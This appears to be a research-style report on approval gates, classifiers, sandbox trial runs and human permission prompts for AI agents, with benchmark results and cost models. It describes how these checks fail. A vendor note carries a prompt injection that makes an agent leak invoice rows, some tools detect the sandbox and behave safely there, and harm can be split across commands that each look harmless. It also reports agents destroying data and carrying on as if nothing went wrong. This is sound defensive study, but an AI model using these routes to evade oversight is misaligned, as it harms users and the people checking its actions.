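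Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

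In another outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The result is weak evidence for the gate itself, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with approvals switched off. Willison (2026) hoped it was right but wanted more independent confirmation.

Edits inside the working folder still skip the classifier in version 2.1.288, which Wu, Chen and colleagues tested in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), so the gap that Ji and colleagues measured remains. OpenAI's Codex has a similar gap, because by default its automatic reviewer examines only requests to act outside the workspace.

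### Gates that ask about reversibility or permission

Other gates that read an action before it runs judge it by different criteria. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser, checks whether the action can be undone (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a model judges each click.

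Having a model judge each click partly solves the problem of a tool that does many things, since one click may open a menu and another may send a tip to the police. But the model judges the click before it happens, so it still has to guess what the button does.

Safety Sentry, by Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. Most guard models only label an action safe or unsafe, which treats a harmless action with a missing detail the same way as an attack. For the shop owner's agent, Safety Sentry's rules would work roughly like this:

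| Proposed action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a part in the price list | Execute | It only reads |
| Pay the supplier, with no amount given | Ask | A critical detail is missing |
| Email every customer | Ask | It has a large effect that nobody can reverse |
| Forward all future mail to an unauthorized outsider | Refuse | It leaks data, whatever the user intended |

There are 14 such rules. Chen, Hu and Wang used them to label 9,203 steps, about half from agents working in real business software and the rest from existing benchmarks. Two language models proposed the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. They then trained a small model on most of the steps and tested it on the others:

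| Guard | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

The general models were not trained on these labels, so the table partly measures how well each guard had learned one team's rules. Still, it shows that a guard can score well on one kind of error by making the other, as with DeepSeek-V3, which made few unnecessary requests for approval because it made few requests overall.

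An operator can adjust how often Safety Sentry asks without retraining it. The model gives each decision a probability. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

$$q = \frac{p_{\text{execute}}}{p_{\text{execute}} + p_{\text{ask}}}$$

and executes the action if *q* is at least a threshold τ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.1 for refusing, so *q* is about 0.67. In the tests, the best balance between the two errors came at τ = 0.38 for a ticketing system and 0.78 for a password store. The guard would therefore execute this action in the first and ask about it in the second.

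The guard can also take a user's preferences into account. In one test, a note about the user changed the correct decision for an otherwise identical action. Safety Sentry was right 88.4% of the time without the note and 87.0% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. However, using the notes makes the guard depend on their quality, and Safety Sentry's accuracy was 81% when they were contradictory or outdated.

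The result most relevant to the shop owner comes from an email service that Chen, Hu and Wang left out of the training. The guard made 85.4% of its decisions correctly on that service. It asked about 16.5% of the actions it should have executed, and executed 7.7% of those it should have asked about.

### One command in two folders

For some commands, no gate can tell from the text what will happen. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. Here is the relevant line of the Makefile, the project's file of build instructions, in two folders:

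```
folder A    clean: delete src/ and .git/
folder B    clean: delete build/
```

The command deletes the source code and its history in folder A, but in folder B it removes files that the next build will recreate. Because the request and the command are the same in both folders, a gate that checks only those has no basis for treating them differently.

Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter that judged the command's text contributed to the failure. Such filters fail because different commands can have the same effect and one command can have different effects. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

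Reading the Makefile would be enough in Wu and colleagues' example. But a Makefile can call a script that calls another script, which may run a compiled program that nobody can easily read.

### Running the command before approving it

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, a gate that runs each shell command before deciding whether to approve it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the files. When it proposes a command, CAPER does the following:

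1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off. It records each request the command makes to the operating system, such as opening a file, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a short effects report. The report lists changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it also shows what changed.
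4. A language model, the approver, receives the report along with the user's task, the conversation and the command, and decides whether these effects fall within the task.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed files and gives the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An allowed command runs only once. The full record of a typical command is 62.5 KB, most of it routine, while the report the approver reads is 0.9 KB. The same approver takes about three seconds with or without the report, and the snapshot and related steps add half a second.

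Comparing the files before and after a command resembles the skip test, because the snapshot shows the files as they would be if the harness had skipped the command. But CAPER compares files inside the folder, so it would detect that the agent had deleted the only price list. CAPER also comes close to meeting Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for an exact undo: it has a complete copy of the earlier files, it can restore them without anyone's help, and no outsider has received anything because the network is off.

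In one test, the agent had to deploy a project using a compiled tool that also overwrote a source file. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed a line of code turning into a comment, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then copied the files itself and finished the task. In another test, a database update also dropped three tables. The report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, but the approver still blocked the update.

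### How much harm CAPER prevented

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems on two benchmarks. SABER, by another group, contains 682 tasks in which carrying out an ordinary request carelessly would leak a password, delete data or cause some other specific harm. Wu and colleagues made the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, by extending tests that Zhong and colleagues had written. It has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites a file. Here are the most informative results:

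| Gate | Tasks ending in harm on SABER | Tasks ending in harm on YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| YoloFS, which undoes changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% |

The four systems not shown all read text, and none did better than auto mode on either benchmark.

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same OpenAI model as the judge, and only the gate differed. Auto mode normally uses one of Anthropic's models, so these figures are better evidence of the value of CAPER's design than of how auto mode performs as shipped. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring after finding false alarms in it, but CAPER was ahead under the original scoring too, with 9.0% against auto mode's 16.0% (lower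 is better).

The improvement varied with the type of harm. Inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced information leaks on SABER from 18.5% of the relevant tasks to 2.2%. Data destruction rose from 13.0% to 18.2%, though with only about 80 tasks this could be chance. The text of a command often makes clear that it deletes data, so the harder question is probably whether the user wanted the deletion, and CAPER's report doesn't include that information.

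CAPER also reduced the share of SABER's tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without a gate to 48.6%. More tasks ended with the agent declining or asking the user for input (19.1%, up from 9.1%). On YoloFS-Ext, however, safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%, because the agent could usually finish the task without the harmful tool after receiving CAPER's explanation of what was wrong.

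### Safe twins and predicted effects

A gate could score well on both benchmarks by blocking almost everything. To check for this, Wu and colleagues made a safe version of each of the 102 dangerous tasks, with the same files, request and command, but a tool that does only what the user asked. Blocking that tool is always a false positive. A gate that reads only the request and the command can't do well on both versions except by luck, since it receives the same text for each.

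Wu and colleagues also tested whether the approver could rely on a prediction of a command's effects instead of observing them. A model made the prediction by reading the command and any files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
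| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observation did (the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks), but they didn't reduce false positives. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, so the approver blocks the tool. An approver can use a prediction to identify a harmful line of code, but to clear a tool, they have to believe that nothing else will happen.

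The twins with compiled tools fit this explanation. The model couldn't read the tools' code, and the approver blocked all 24 twins when it saw predicted effects but only one when it saw observed effects. Even when the tools were short, readable scripts, the approver blocked 46% of the twins when it saw predicted effects and none when it saw observed effects.

The usefulness of an effects report depends on the model reading it and on the details it includes. Showing observed effects to a weaker approver reduced the share of twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. When Wu and colleagues left out the contents of changed files, harm with the stronger approver rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Without those contents, an overwritten file appeared only as a file that had changed size.

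### What a trial run can miss

Restoring a snapshot only undoes changes inside the container. An email sent during the trial run would stay in the supplier's mailbox, so CAPER switches the network off. The approver can still see that a command tried to connect to an outside address and which files it read first.

Without a network, though, a command may fail at the first connection, and the report won't include the effects of any later steps. An allowed command isn't run again, so it can't do anything that requires a connection. Wu and colleagues suggest letting commands reach approved sites such as package registries, because whatever they download stays in the container and a rollback removes it. But a rollback can't undo the request itself, which may already have sent the site information. Another suggestion is a proxy that records each request and answers with a placeholder.

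One sandbox run may not be representative, because a tool's behavior can depend on the time, chance or its environment. An attacker could also write a tool that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapts to CAPER.

A command can cause harm long after the approver has made its decision. If a command put a wrong price in the list that the shop emails to customers every night, CAPER's report would show the changed price, but the email would go out later. The approver is instructed to watch for anything a command sets up to run later, such as at the next build or startup. This works only if the approver can recognize the setup, and an attacker could split it among several commands that each look harmless.

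CAPER has the same gap as auto mode, because it checks shell commands and leaves file edits to the harness. If an edit adds harmful code, CAPER can observe the effect when a later command runs that code, but it never examines an edit that does harm by itself, such as one that overwrites a settings file. Taking a snapshot before each edit and reporting the change would close much of this gap.

### Undoing actions afterwards

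*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting an agent act first and having a person check the outcome afterwards. It argued that people find it much easier to judge a result than code that hasn't run. If the result is wrong, the person undoes it. For example, the system can copy an email before deleting it so that the user can get it back. To limit storage, the system can group actions and save the state only at certain points.

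Patil and colleagues recognized that some actions cannot be undone. Their main example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. For such cases they proposed limiting the damage in advance, such as by letting the agent read email but not send it. With that restriction, the shop owner's agent would be safe but unable to answer the supplier.

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, makes it much more practical to undo an agent's changes. It holds them all in a separate area, so the real files stay unchanged until the user approves the result. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. But nobody can undo reading a secret, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent opens a protected file.

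Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Code with YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In eight, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. The original files were still safe because the user had not yet approved any changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

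The approach did less well in Wu and colleagues' larger test, YoloFS-Ext. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. The agent had to notice its own mistakes, whereas CAPER gives that job to a separate model.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues reproduced only the part that the agent uses, and judged the files before the user's final review. Their version also blocked nothing, so it didn't ask the user before the agent read a secret. A careful user could have rejected many of the harmful changes in the final review, and prevented some of the leaks by refusing the agent access to secrets. The remaining harm would depend on how carefully the user reviewed a whole session's changes at once.

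### The same effect with and without permission

Even a complete list of effects doesn't show whether the user agreed to them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests gates on this point. Each scenario has four versions, with the same operation and effect but different evidence of permission. For example, a permission might cover less than the agent needs, or come from someone who had no right to give it. The operation is permitted in two of the four versions, so a gate that always approves or always rejects gets half of them wrong, as would one that judged only by effects.

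CAPER's approver receives the whole conversation so that it can judge whether the user permitted an action, but the conversation can also mislead it. On YoloFS-Ext, an approver that received only the command and its observed effects let harm through in 1.0% of tasks and blocked none of the safe twins. When the conversation was added, it let harm through in 7.8% of tasks. The users in those tasks never wanted the hidden damage, so the conversation couldn't have justified it. In other tasks, an approver that didn't know the request couldn't tell whether the owner had ordered a deletion.

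Anthropic found a similar pattern when it chose what to show its classifier. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Also removing the user's messages made it catch more, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Together, these results suggest showing an approver the user's words and the observed effects, but little of what the agent wrote in between. The approver would still have to decide whether "Clean up the PR" gave permission to overwrite a shared history.

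## Do people catch the harmful actions they are asked to approve?

The user who typed "Clean up the PR" is a better source than any classifier on whether they wanted the agent to overwrite a shared history, so it makes sense to ask them. But asking helps only if they read the question and refuse when they should, which most people in a 2026 test did not do.

### One dangerous command in each session

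Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

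The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions instead of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused six, or about 5%. If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and a person, the share of commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

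Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

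### Would developers do better in their own code?

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a developer protecting a real database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Developers might miss more harmful commands at work, where they aren't being tested and the commands may look ordinary.

The choice of commands probably favored auto mode. Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved in these decisions because some of the necessary information, such as the user's tolerance for risk, isn't in anything the model reads. Recognizing a clearly dangerous command takes little of that information, so the gap between auto mode and the testers might have been smaller for commands that were harmful only in light of the user's plans. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers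 and auto mode stopped in this study, and a gate can catch most dangerous commands by stopping too many harmless ones as well.

Some of the evidence comes from real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

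Developers' own accounts suggest that the setting matters somewhat. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners about permission prompts. Of these, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read prompts carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

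The developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reported less scrutiny. Of 203 respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was nearly the same (61%) among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who knew of none (43%). Respondents most often skipped close review when approving access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%), the type of action an "external" label is supposed to draw attention to.

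### Why people reject plans but approve commands

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents to them.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The figure for plans is more informative, because it shows that users readily object when they have something they can judge.

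A plan also lets users check whether the agent has understood what they want, which they know best. A permission prompt often requires them to predict what a line of code will do, and many have no special ability to do that. In the survey of 203 developers, the most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

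Many users set their agents to skip some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues examined.

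### When harmful requests are rare

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

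Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. This probably helped participants catch the bad requests, as did the fact that more than a third of all requests were bad. Of 34 participants, only seven approved a bad request to post publicly that the user was traveling, while 30 approved one to call the airport to confirm a flight. The study counted the call as a failure, but some users might have welcomed it.

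Another group could set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. They had explicitly approved most of what got through. Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't automatically make people more careful with the remaining ones.

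Harmful requests are much rarer outside a study, and rare things are easy to miss. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session, where half the cases had cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes similar results for airport security staff and describes the effect as hard to reduce. Reading a command differs from searching an image, but a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands likewise has reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

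### An allowed file with forbidden contents

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what the approval prompt shows. Zhong and colleagues point out that this is usually a command rather than its effects. A report like CAPER's adds the effects of that one command, but sometimes the harm depends on what happened several steps earlier.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent then does the following:

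1. It reads the invoices and a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection.
2. Because of the injection, it copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`.
3. It asks for approval to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

In the third step, the tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. The one-bit note caused a similar problem because the step that sent the acceptance didn't show why the note held a 1.

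Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
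| Also the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen, the researchers' own Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction verbatim, along with the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons is a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the request with the restriction.

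Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The ledger's advantage over the log is less certain. After adjusting for differences in the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file's contents passed through several other files.

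Reviewers with more information also refused more harmless requests, so general caution may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain most of it, because approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points between the first screen and the last, while approvals of harmless requests fell by about six. Half of the requests were unsafe, so all four screens would probably perform worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rarer.

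### What the monitor found

The ledger depends on a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which sources each file came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions.

Hossain and colleagues then let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. One agent had carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 attacked runs, and blocking reduced this to six. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. A second agent's results were similar.

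The monitor needed both the history and the user's restriction. It normally caught 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 20.0% when it kept no record of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction, it caught 37.5% and raised three times as many false alarms. With some of the agent's activity missing from the record, it caught 63.8%. Such gaps would often occur when an agent works through several companies' services, because the record would be complete only if each service reported what it did with a file.

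### Approving one file and sending another

Suppose the reviewer rejects `report.csv`, the agent replaces the raw rows with totals, and the reviewer approves the new version. If the agent changes the file again before sending it, the log entry "approved: send report.csv to the auditor" still appears to cover sending the changed file.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a way to prevent this. A log entry that "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice saw, and an agent that holds the password can act without consulting the log at all. In their design, only a small separate program, the adapter, holds the password or key needed for the final action. It acts only if the approval passes four checks:

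- **Path:** the steps that actually ran included the required approval.
- **Rules:** the reviewer decided under the same version of the approval rules, with the same recorded history.
- **Content:** the file or change about to go out is identical to the approved one.
- **Reuse:** if the system relies on an earlier decision, the circumstances match, the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority, and the system writes a new record. An automatic rule must pass its own checks.

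The adapter checks the content by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Changing one figure in `report.csv` would change its hash, and the adapter would refuse to send the file. The system also stores the evidence that the reviewer saw, so if an approval turns out to be wrong, someone can find out whether the reviewer overlooked the raw rows or was never shown them. In ETAS, a separate grant check ties an approval to particular content.

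Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design. Their checker correctly accepted or rejected 999 artificial workflow plans, including plans with a missing approval or the wrong kind of approval. They also converted 271,035 recorded decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions into their format. For all 252,386 records that included the reviewed content, the recomputed hash matched the original.

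The same data shows how risky it is to reuse approvals. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a system that skipped a review whenever someone had already decided a case with matching recorded details:

| Type of decision | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the recorded decision was different |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Translations | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% |

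Two writers may reasonably disagree about the same suggestion, so a different decision isn't necessarily a better one. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about buttons like "Always allow", which apply one answer to later requests that may match far less closely. A rule that skipped review for supposedly low-risk translations did worse, as people had made a different decision in roughly 63% of the additional cases it skipped.

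These tests didn't include a working agent that tried to get around the adapter, and the design assumes that the agent can't obtain the password some other way. The adapter also doesn't make reviewers more attentive, so if the shop owner approves the raw rows without reading them, those exact rows will still reach the auditor.

### When is a prompt worth its cost?

A prompt prevents a loss only if the action is harmful and the reviewer stops it. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss it would cause, *d* the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the owner pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the reviewer misses a harmful action, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

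$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

For illustration, suppose that one action in 1,000 would cause a loss of 10,000 dollars, and that each prompt costs 50 cents of the reviewer's time (30 seconds at 60 dollars an hour). Here is the value of a prompt at the detection rates from Anthropic's study:

| Chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action | Expected loss prevented | Left after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
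| 17% (early in a session) | 1.70 dollars | 1.20 dollars |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 1.36 dollars | 86 cents |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 50 cents | Nothing |

At 5%, asking for approval only breaks even. It loses money once the owner counts the harmless actions that the reviewer refuses. If the reviewer refuses 3% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes 5 dollars of work, that adds about 15 cents to the average cost of a prompt.

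Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more elaborate model for tasks with many steps. It weighs the time spent checking an agent's work against the time spent finding and redoing mistakes later. In a test with 48 people, checks placed by the model reduced task completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. But the model assumes that a person who checks will find the mistake, and participants in the paper's preliminary study failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. That assumption fails badly for permission prompts, so the simple rule above includes *d*.

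The rule can also be used to judge whether a prompt is worth adding after another gate. In Anthropic's study, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. With the same illustrative loss, asking a person about everything auto mode allows would cost 50 cents per prompt and prevent about 6 cents of loss. People might do better if they saw fewer prompts, but they would have to stop dangerous commands almost nine times as often to break even.

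Better information can be worth the extra time. Reviewers took about 17 seconds longer with the Cumulative Consent Ledger than with a short description, and that time costs 28 cents at the same wage. At the detection rates in that study, the ledger would prevent $3.08 more in losses per prompt. If harmful actions were rarer and reviewers therefore caught them only a tenth as often with either format, the benefit would fall to 31 cents, barely enough to cover the extra time.

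### How harmless prompts weaken the others

Defining "external" too broadly adds prompts that can't prevent anything. Suppose the shop owner's agent takes ten actions in a long session that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a 10,000-dollar loss, such as sending payments. Under a narrow rule, the agent asks for approval only for these ten. Under a broad rule, it also asks about 90 harmless actions, such as looking up public catalogues and saving drafts online, mixed in with the risky ones. Assume the owner stops 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

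| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10 | 100 |
| Average chance that the owner stops a harmful action | 17% | 11% |
| Expected loss prevented | 17 dollars | 11 dollars |
| Cost of asking | 5 dollars | 50 dollars |
| Net result | 12 dollars gained | 39 dollars lost |

The 90 extra prompts cost 45 dollars of the owner's time and increase losses from the risky actions by 6 dollars, so each prompt costs about 57 cents rather than the 50 cents for time alone. The real cost may be higher, because the extra prompts make harmful requests a smaller share of what the owner sees, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare.

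Unnecessary approval questions make later ones less effective, but the developers who label the tools rarely bear the resulting losses. The Model Context Protocol's defaults encourage them to mark a tool as external or destructive when in doubt, which seems cautious but adds more questions. If a payment request comes after 50 questions about catalogue searches and drafts, asking about it prevents an expected loss of $0.50 instead of $1.70, although the payment is just as risky.
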